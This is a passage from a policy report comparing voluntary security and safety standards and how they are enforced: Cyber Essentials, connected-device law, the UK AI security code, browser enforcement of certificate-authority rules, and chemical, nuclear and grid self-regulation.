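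| Employees | Basic certificates | Of which also Plus | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 4,801 | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 3,679 | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 2,150 | 51.6% |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 3.3% |

The government's total of 61,430 counts Plus holders twice, because it adds the two grades together and each Plus holder must first get the basic certificate. The percentages in the table are probably still a little high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some holders are charities or public bodies, which the business totals leave out. The 46,245 certificates equal about 0.8 per cent of all 5.5 million private businesses, including people who work alone, compared with about 0.7 per cent for the year to March 2025.

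The scheme is growing steadily, by about 20 per cent in the latest year, but at that growth rate it would still take about 15 years to reach half of all employers. CyberSmart estimates that about 85 per cent of certificates due to expire in the latest quarter were renewed.

Cost is one obstacle, and the fee is only a small part of it. Pye Tait estimated from a survey that the average total cost, including the work needed to pass, is £1,894 for firms with fewer than 10 employees, £4,741 for small firms, £6,267 for medium-sized firms and £31,459 for large firms. That is at least £210 per employee in the smallest group and at most £126 in the largest. The new discount saves a firm in the smallest group £240, or about 13 per cent of its average total. Many of these firms also have nobody who understands the questions.

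The benefit is hard to see, because a firm can't observe the attacks that the controls prevented. Customers could make up for that by rewarding certified suppliers, but outside public contracts they seldom ask for certification. When Pye Tait asked users for the main reason they first certified, 35 per cent named a contract, 17 per cent a customer's requirement and only 16 per cent their own security. A certificate doesn't always reduce paperwork. One large company complained that being certified had never allowed it to skip questions on a customer questionnaire.

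Firms can also adopt the controls without paying for a certificate. In a 2023 government survey that Pye Tait cites, 20 per cent of businesses reported having all five in place, many times the share that held a certificate. Businesses may exaggerate in such surveys, but low take-up of the certificate doesn't mean all uncertified firms are unprotected.

Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI, interviewed in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, complained that the government had offered incentives but no penalties, though he also doubted whether making the scheme compulsory would be worth the cost of enforcement.

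### When large buyers insist

The government wants large companies to require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers. Because all buyers use the same standard, a supplier can satisfy several of them with one certificate.

St James's Place, a large pensions company, asked its more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. It told the NCSC that security incidents then fell by around 80 per cent. This is better evidence than the insurance figure in one respect, because the company asked careless partners to certify as well as careful ones. However, the NCSC's brochure gives no incident counts, dates or comparison group, and the company may have made other security improvements at the same time.

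Clark claimed in the same 2024 speech that organisations which require third parties to hold the certificate are known to have fewer incidents involving them. Pye Tait's survey provides little support for this claim. Of the 315 users who answered a question about it, 8 per cent had noticed a reduction, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent couldn't tell.

*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that no organisation certified in the latest year because a customer had asked. This is probably a classification error. In CyberSmart's longer series, the answer "required by a customer" dropped to zero in 2024 and stayed there, which suggests that the form no longer offered it. In the year to June 2026, 5,736 certificates went to firms that needed one for a commercial contract and 5,291 to firms that needed one for a government contract. Together with requirements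 from regulators, insurers and grant-makers, these contracts accounted for about 29 per cent of all certificates. A further 40 per cent of applicants wanted to give customers confidence, and some of them may have been under informal pressure to certify.

Many large buyers have so far made weaker commitments than the publicity implies. The Record reported in October 2024 that a group of major banks had pledged to put Cyber Essentials into their supplier requirements, but Clark described the same agreement as a commitment to explore ways to expand its role. Over 230 organisations have since signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge. Muncaster says it obliges them to demand the certificate throughout their supply chains, but CyberSmart, a founding signatory, says they must require it "where the risk warrants it", which leaves the decision to the buyer.

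Such requirements also pass the cost to the supplier. The few users who told Pye Tait that they might stop requiring certificates were mainly worried about that cost, and most of those interviewed said they lacked the time or resources to help suppliers certify. Signatories of the pledge can now refer groups of small suppliers for free certification, and some of these suppliers will also get a free adviser.

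### Connected devices: from code to law

Owners could do little about weak security in their home devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's websites with traffic. Many owners noticed nothing, so they had no reason to pay more for a safer model.

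In October 2018 the government published its *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, with 13 guidelines for makers of devices such as smart speakers, doorbells and baby monitors. The first three asked manufacturers to stop using default passwords, give the public a way to report security flaws, and keep the software updated. The others covered matters such as encrypting communications and deleting personal data. ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, issued a version of the code as a technical specification in February 2019. In June 2020 it published a fuller version as a European standard, EN 303 645, which turned the guidelines into several dozen detailed requirements and recommendations.

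Manufacturers were slow to adopt the code. HP and Centrica Hive publicly signed up when it appeared, but few others did. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checked several hundred device makers each year to see whether they gave security researchers a way to report flaws. About one in ten did in 2018, and fewer than one in five did in 2020. This guideline was among the cheapest to follow, since a small manufacturer needs little more than a web page and somebody to read the messages, so cost can't explain most of the delay. The government concluded that shoppers could not tell a secure device from an insecure one, which left manufacturers with little to gain from improving security. In 2019 it consulted on options including a compulsory security label, but then decided to legislate for minimum requirements.

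The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* and its regulations took effect on 29 April 2024. They draw on the first three guidelines:

- Each device's password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user.
- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reports of security flaws, and say when the person reporting one will get an acknowledgement and progress updates.
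- The manufacturer must publish the minimum period, with an end date, for which it will provide security updates.

The third rule is weaker than the guideline it is based on. The code recommended that manufacturers keep their software updated, but the law only requires them to state how long they will do so, with no minimum. A manufacturer could comply by announcing a very short period, although shoppers could at least compare it with a rival's.

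Manufacturers that meet the matching provisions of EN 303 645 count as complying with the law, an arrangement close to the European presumption of conformity. Manufacturers assess their own conformity and write a statement of compliance, and importers and shops may not supply a product without one. The product safety regulator can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The security requirements are the same for manufacturers of every size.

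Parliament could do this more easily for devices than for Cyber Essentials. An inspector can check the password rule by buying one camera, and the result should hold for every other camera of that model. Enforcing the five Cyber Essentials controls at 1.4 million employers would mean inspecting each one's network.

### The AI security code

DSIT published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Like the device code, it is voluntary, contains 13 principles and went to ETSI.

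| Step | Connected devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Government code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| European standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Legal duties begin | April 2024 | None |

The change from a technical specification to a European standard matters because a European standard needs wider agreement. An ETSI committee can approve a specification, but a European standard goes through public consultation and a vote of national standards bodies, which must then adopt it as a national standard. EN 304 223 is separate from the standards that support the European Union's AI Act.

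The code covers an AI system from design to disposal. Developers must assess threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data to change how the model behaves. They must keep an inventory of their models and data, control who has access to them, and be able to restore a system to a known good state after an attack. They must test the security of models and systems before release, though the code only recommends using independent testers. When they pass model components to others, they must publish cryptographic hashes, short strings that let a recipient check that nobody has altered the files. Other clauses cover reporting flaws, security updates, activity logs and the safe disposal of old data and models.

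These are mostly requirements for processes. The code doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to attack, and it covers security rather than everything that could make an AI system dangerous. A developer could protect a model thoroughly against theft and tampering and still release it with harmful capabilities. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, works on best practice for those wider risks.

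The code has no lighter tier for small developers, and the government offers no certificate for it comparable to Cyber Essentials. Small firms can get help from an implementation guide, which ETSI has also issued in its own version. The guide explains how each principle applies to several kinds of organisation, including a firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model and a developer that releases a language model openly. The duties also vary with a firm's role. For example, a business that only adapts someone else's model has fewer training records to keep, but it must still check what its supplier provides and test its own system.

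No British law yet requires AI developers to follow the code or EN 304 223. If ministers follow the device precedent, they will probably start with clauses that an outsider can check easily, such as a public contact for reporting flaws or published hashes. Threat assessments and security testing matter more for most AI systems, but a regulator would need access to the developer's records and the expertise to judge the work to enforce those clauses.

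## Web certificates: baseline requirements enforced by browsers

A web certificate is a small file that helps a browser tell a real website from an impostor. The organisations that issue these files, called certificate authorities, have had a common standard since 2012. They follow it because browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust and remove those that break the rules. Browser makers have removed some of the largest authorities because, unlike acquiring banks, they lose no fees by doing so.

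### What a certificate authority does

Suppose someone visits a bank's website over a café's wi-fi. The site sends the browser a certificate containing the bank's domain name, a public key and the digital signature of a certificate authority. Before signing, the authority should have checked that the applicant controlled that domain. The bank keeps the matching private key secret, so an impostor who copies the certificate can't use it. The browser checks the signature and traces it back to a root certificate, one of a set that came with the browser or operating system. Authorities generally use the root key to sign intermediate certificates, then use the intermediate keys to sign websites' certificates.

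Any trusted authority can normally sign a certificate for any domain. A bank can choose the most careful authority, but browsers will also accept a certificate in the bank's name from the least careful one. If browsers trusted 100 authorities, and each had an independent 1-in-200 chance of a serious failure in a given year, every website would have about a 39 per cent chance of being exposed to at least one such failure that year.

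### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, failed in this way in 2011. According to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*, attackers controlled some of its servers by 17 June, and the company detected the incident two days later. On 10 July the attackers made a false certificate for Google's domains.

*Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities about the attack. For almost two months, someone used the false certificates to spy on email and web browsing in Iran. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that this may have affected up to 300,000 users there. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found that the attackers had compromised every server that managed DigiNotar's certificates,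 according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but warned that the list was incomplete. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the attack.

### The Baseline Requirements

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. The DigiNotar break-in can't have been the only reason, because the Forum's *Ballot 62* (2011) approved the document's fiftieth draft, and work on it had probably begun well before then. The rules cover how an authority verifies applicants, what a certificate must contain, how long keys must be, how the authority protects its systems, when it must revoke a certificate, and how auditors check all this. The Forum amends them by ballot.

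CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011) states that the rules are not mandatory "unless and until they become adopted and enforced" by the makers of software that relies on certificates. The Forum therefore asked browser and operating system makers to admit only compliant certificate authorities to their trusted lists. ADMIN Magazine's *Forum Approves Requirements for SSL/TLS Certificates* (2011) names Symantec and Entrust among the authorities that had already committed to the rules. Browser makers later removed both companies from their trusted lists.

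### From audit to removal

Enforcement starts with an outside audit, which a certificate authority must repeat regularly to stay on browsers' lists of trusted authorities. The authority hires and pays the auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of trusted roots and decide separately which certificate authorities to include. An authority must pass an audit, but passing doesn't guarantee inclusion. Google's policy for Chrome also requires an authority to bring users more value than risk.

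When something goes wrong, the authority must publicly report what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. It also revokes the faulty certificates. Anyone can read these reports and question the authority. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), a page on the Indian authority eMudhra, had 124 followers within about three weeks, and an outside researcher had posted evidence there alongside the company's own files.

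As a last step, a browser can remove a certificate authority from its list of trusted authorities. Visitors to a site with a certificate from that authority then see a full-page warning, so few sites would buy its certificates.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, searchable logs that nobody can secretly edit. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox require proof of logging before they trust a certificate.

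With this in place, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar attackers' false certificate unless it had been logged. If the attackers had logged it, Google could have found it, because domain owners can run software that monitors the logs for their domain names.

Searching the logs costs very little and doesn't require the authority's permission, whereas Rahaman and colleagues had to pay for scans to test the card industry's checkers. But Helme (2026) points out in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that the logs detect bad certificates without preventing them, and that much software outside browsers never consults them. The logs also can't show how an authority stores its keys or trains its staff.

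### Symantec

Symantec was one of the largest authorities and owned brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested.

On 19 January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer posted a list of further suspicious certificates to a public Mozilla forum after finding them in the logs. According to Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017), some were for domains whose owners had not asked for them. The investigation that followed, described in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) puts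 the number of improperly issued certificates at over 30,000, a count that Symantec disputed.

Google proposed a penalty in March 2017 and settled on a plan in late July, after a long public debate. The plan had three stages:

- From 1 December 2017, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they came from systems run by DigiCert, a rival that was buying the business.
- From about 17 April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest.
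- From about 23 October 2018, Chrome would reject almost everything else from the old systems.

Full removal therefore came 21 months after Ayer's post. For much of that time, Chrome users still relied on certificates from systems Google no longer trusted. A sudden removal would have ended that risk sooner, but also put warnings on many legitimate websites and perhaps taught people to ignore such warnings.

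### Entrust

Google based its case against Entrust on the company's record. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024), published on 27 June, cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, as documented in public incident reports, but doesn't mention a stolen key or a forged certificate. In one dispute that spring, Entrust had issued thousands of certificates without a required web link and then resisted revoking them. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it.

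A missing link doesn't endanger anyone by itself, but an authority that is slow to revoke a harmless certificate may also be slow to revoke a dangerous one, and the DigiNotar case had shown that delay can do harm. Google is easier to fault for tolerating the pattern for six years.

Entrust's customers had an easier transition than Symantec's. Chrome rejected only certificates logged after 11 November 2024, so older ones worked until they expired. Google used the logs' timestamps because an authority sets the issue date on its own certificates and could backdate them. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could override the block.

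### The weak keys of 2026

In April 2025 eMudhra created keys for eight intermediate certificates. Each private key should have been a random 384-bit number, but because of a flaw in the procedure, all eight were between 1 and 255. One was 4. Helme explains that the public key is the private number multiplied by a fixed point on a mathematical curve. Reversing that multiplication is impractical when the number is huge, but here anyone could have tried every possible value in under a second and then issued a certificate for any website.

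*Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that two independent audits missed the flaw. Sectigo, another certificate authority, had signed the same eight keys under its own root. The public keys passed every structural check, so the only way to find the problem was to guess small numbers. Nobody reported trying this for 18 months.

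The response was much faster than in 2011. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received a report at 20:06 on 17 October 2026 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome also blocked them that evening. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, dates Apple's block to 19 October and Microsoft's to 20 October. It also notes that the logs contained no certificates issued with the eight keys, so nobody could have used a forgery against browsers that enforce logging.

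On 22 October, eMudhra announced that it would leave the global web certificate business. In early November, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cutoff for the company's remaining root because eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its other keys. Microsoft has also withdrawn its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

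### Small and large authorities

The Baseline Requirements have no lighter tier for small authorities. This makes sense because a small authority can sign a false certificate for Google as easily as a large one can. Browsers have also removed authorities of very different sizes. In 2025 Google removed Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, and the reasons The Stack quoted match those given for Entrust almost word for word.

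The notice that Google gave has varied:

| Authority | Announcement | Last day for new certificates | Notice | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 11 September 2017 | 1 December 2017 | 12 weeks | Rejected in stages by October 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 20 weeks | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 9 weeks | Accepted until expiry |
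| eMudhra's remaining root | Early November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 2 weeks at most | Accepted until expiry |

The smaller authorities got less time than Entrust, but this is weak evidence of bias. They probably had fewer customers to move, and eMudhra had already announced its exit after a serious failure. A better test would use the public incident reports to compare how many violations of similar seriousness browser makers tolerated from each authority before removing it.

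Google's test of value against risk puts small authorities at a disadvantage. If two authorities are equally careful, they pose a similar risk, but the one that serves more websites is more valuable to Chrome's users. Fixed compliance costs add to that disadvantage. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports that web certificates brought in only about 1 per cent of eMudhra's revenue, and that the company said it was leaving the business partly because of the growing compliance burden.

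### Objections to the browsers' power

A handful of companies, most of them American, decide which certificate authorities can do business on the web. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. Defenders can point out that the evidence is public and that browser makers often agree. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, from the project behind Chrome, describes the Symantec removal as a consensus across browsers. These checks make a purely self-serving removal harder, but an authority still has no independent body to appeal to. OMB expects organisations that write voluntary consensus standards to have an appeals procedure, and one seems at least as important for organisations that enforce them.

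National governments may also object. eMudhra was one of very few Indian certificate authorities that the major browsers trusted. India's IT ministry said it was investigating the incident, but also defended the company and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering".

Removal also harms customers who did nothing wrong. Some Symantec customers had to replace their certificates twice. After the eMudhra incident, people reported to Mozilla that two Indian government websites would no longer load securely, including the one where small businesses register.

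The main reply is that these customers can switch. A certificate from one trusted authority works as well as a certificate from another, and eMudhra offered free replacements through partners, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026). Easy switching makes the threat of removal credible. A gatekeeper for AI would have less leverage if customers could not replace a model so easily. Switching certificates should get easier still. In April 2025 the Forum voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, then in steps to 47 days by March 2029. Sites will have to automate renewal, and certificates from a removed authority will expire sooner.

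Browser makers have much less control over other software. Many programming tools, servers and household devices carry their own copy of a trusted list and never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. eMudhra's weak intermediate certificates were due to expire in April 2040, so a device that nobody updates could keep accepting forged certificates for more than 13 years.

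## Chemicals, nuclear power and electricity: industries that policed themselves

The American chemical, nuclear power and electricity industries began without a gatekeeper like the browser makers and tried to police their own members. One company's accident could bring public anger and new regulation on all the others, so each had a reason to care how its rivals behaved. The chemical industry's programme did not measurably reduce pollution, although it may have reduced accidents. The nuclear industry's inspections appear to have improved safety. The electricity industry's voluntary rules failed so badly in 2003 that Congress made them compulsory.

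Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite evidence that companies suffer for each other's mistakes. In one study, a drug company's recall reduced 50 rivals' share values by 1 per cent. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also found that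 only people living near a chemical plant distinguished one company from another.

Every member of the association had to take part. Six codes set out more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products and relations with neighbours. The codes required these practices but not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

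Responsible Care was a management-system standard that relied on self-attestation. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

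### Why poor performers join

A scheme like this is open to adverse selection. Suppose an industry has 50 careful firms, which deserve a safety score of 80 out of 100, and 50 careless firms, which deserve 40. Outsiders can't see the individual scores, so they judge each firm by the average for its group. If only the careful firms join the scheme, outsiders rate members at 80 and all other firms at 40. A careless firm can then nearly double its rating by joining, which takes only some paperwork.

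Once all 100 firms have joined, the average for members is 60. The careful firms get less credit than they deserve, so they have a reason to leave and advertise their own records, or to spend less on safety. Either response lowers the average again. In a related problem, which economists call moral hazard, a firm reduces its efforts after joining because the scheme's reputation protects it. An inspection can prevent both problems if careless firms fail it and lose something when they do.

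King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals, to look for adverse selection. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

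Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same business. This fits adverse selection, but many of them must have belonged to the association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined for the programme's reputation. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. The programme had a disproportionate number of poor performers throughout, but the cycle of decline in the example above did not occur. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

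### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox also compared how quickly members and non-members reduced their emissions. Before 1990, the two groups improved at similar rates. From 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. The gap was smaller when King and Lenox analysed individual plants, where the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members and 6 points for members.

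These results don't prove that joining slowed a firm down. In a stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, members still improved more slowly after 1990, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so that analysis had few changes in membership to draw on. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members. A comparison group is essential because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a large fall in its members' pollution even if the programme had done nothing.

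*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

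Their method tries to remove the effect of firms choosing to join. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it becomes cheaper for the whole company to meet the programme's goals, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The researchers use only this kind of variation in membership to estimate how membership itself affects a plant. The method fails if the clean-up in New Jersey also makes it easier to reduce pollution in Louisiana, for instance because Dow's engineers share what they learned.

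The size of the increase is uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample, and most versions of its analysis showed no average effect on pollution per employee, though a few showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution. It also reports that average air pollution per employee, again weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 per cent a year among members and 2.6 per cent among non-members during the 1990s. The unfavourable result therefore depends on the adjustments for past pollution, plant size, industry and the decision to join. Those adjustments are reasonable, because members started out dirtier and may have had more easy reductions to make. But they make the 15.9 per cent figure less certain than both studies' finding that membership brought no measurable reduction.

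One possible reason for an increase is that membership reduced outside pressure. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If inspectors trusted the programme more than its results justified, joining would have most helped the firms with the most problems to hide.

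### Better results on accidents

Research on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define an accident as one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same.

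Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimated that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9 per cent. This larger estimate is hard to take literally. It implies a starting rate of 6.7 per 100 plants for these accidents alone, but the main estimate implies a rate of only 4.3 for accidents of every kind. Both rates can't be right unless the definitions or samples differ. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that even the smaller fall in the main estimate would save $180 million a year.

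A programme could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, so firms have their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing explosions. Routine emissions cost the company little, and few people notice them. Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that the harm one firm's accident did to its rivals grew after the industry's crisis and shrank after the programme began. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can help its members by changing how the public sees a problem, without solving it.

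### Outside certification

The association responded to criticism by adding checks. It introduced voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced compulsory outside certification in 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification began in 2005, and every member had to have its headquarters and plants audited by the end of 2007, then renew its certificate every three years.

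Two studies tested whether certification made a difference by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, so that industry-wide trends would not count as effects of certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

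The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, so a dirty plant with an orderly system could pass. The codes had also come to demand little beyond the law, and a company that already obeyed it had few further changes to make when the auditors arrived. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

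### Inspections by other nuclear plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and to obey stricter federal rules as well. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

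The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies. INPO evaluated each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other nuclear companies who joined for that one inspection.

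The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing its report. It examined maintenance, engineering and training, and watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to do only what was on the list. Team members also took ideas back to their own plants, and INPO circulated useful lessons to the whole industry without naming the plant they came from.

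This level of scrutiny is expensive. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. Companies paid according to the number of reactors they owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which many government agencies struggle to do.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent received a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

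Besides avoiding embarrassment, companies had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. They insured their plants against accidental damage and lost output through a mutual insurer they owned, which could see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, which no company had ever tried to do. The insurer was a gatekeeper, much like the fire insurers who supported the first electrical code.

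### Peach Bottom and the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could order a plant to shut down. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants. The National Commission describes Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, as the case that established INPO's authority. It says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987, and that several top executives lost their jobs because of INPO's later criticism.

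INPO could do little by itself, as shown by a letter from its president that Austin (1988) of the Philadelphia Electric Company forwarded to the NRC. In December 1984, INPO found declining performance at the company's Peach Bottom plant and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5. The plant kept running for another 15 months, even though INPO sent more letters and inspectors and its president met the chief executive in person.

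The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987 after reports that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers hired by the company to work alongside the operators, who went to the regulator after the company's managers failed to fix the problem. INPO's inspectors had found slack supervision, but the letter doesn't mention them catching anyone asleep. After the shutdown, INPO put much more pressure on the company. INPO's president wrote to a committee of the company's board, blaming senior managers for the plant's problems, and asked for the letter to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The NRC later imposed a civil penalty on the company, the largest ever for a utility according to NRC (1988).

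Peer pressure failed for more than two years at this plant, the worst in the country among those whose records are public in such detail. It worked once the plant was closed and the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen it.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants became safer by several measures. The National Commission reports that emergency reactor shutdowns became much less frequent over INPO's first 30 years, and that a measure of collective radiation fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Plants also ran more efficiently.

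INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The NRC, insurers and the workplace safety regulator all inspected plants throughout the period. Operators gained decades of experience, and owners closed some of the weakest plants. Unexpected reactor shutdowns are also expensive, so companies had a commercial reason to prevent the same events INPO was trying to prevent.

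INPO also has no comparison group, because all the nuclear operators belonged to it, whereas most chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether plants improved after a bad grade. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore a plausible mechanism and a good record, which is weaker than the statistical evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

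### Voluntary rules for the power grid

Power companies share a network, so a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbours within seconds. In November 1965 a fault in Ontario left about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The industry responded in 1968 by founding the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For almost four decades, NERC published voluntary rules on matters such as how much spare capacity to keep, how to train operators and how quickly to restore a safe margin after losing a line.

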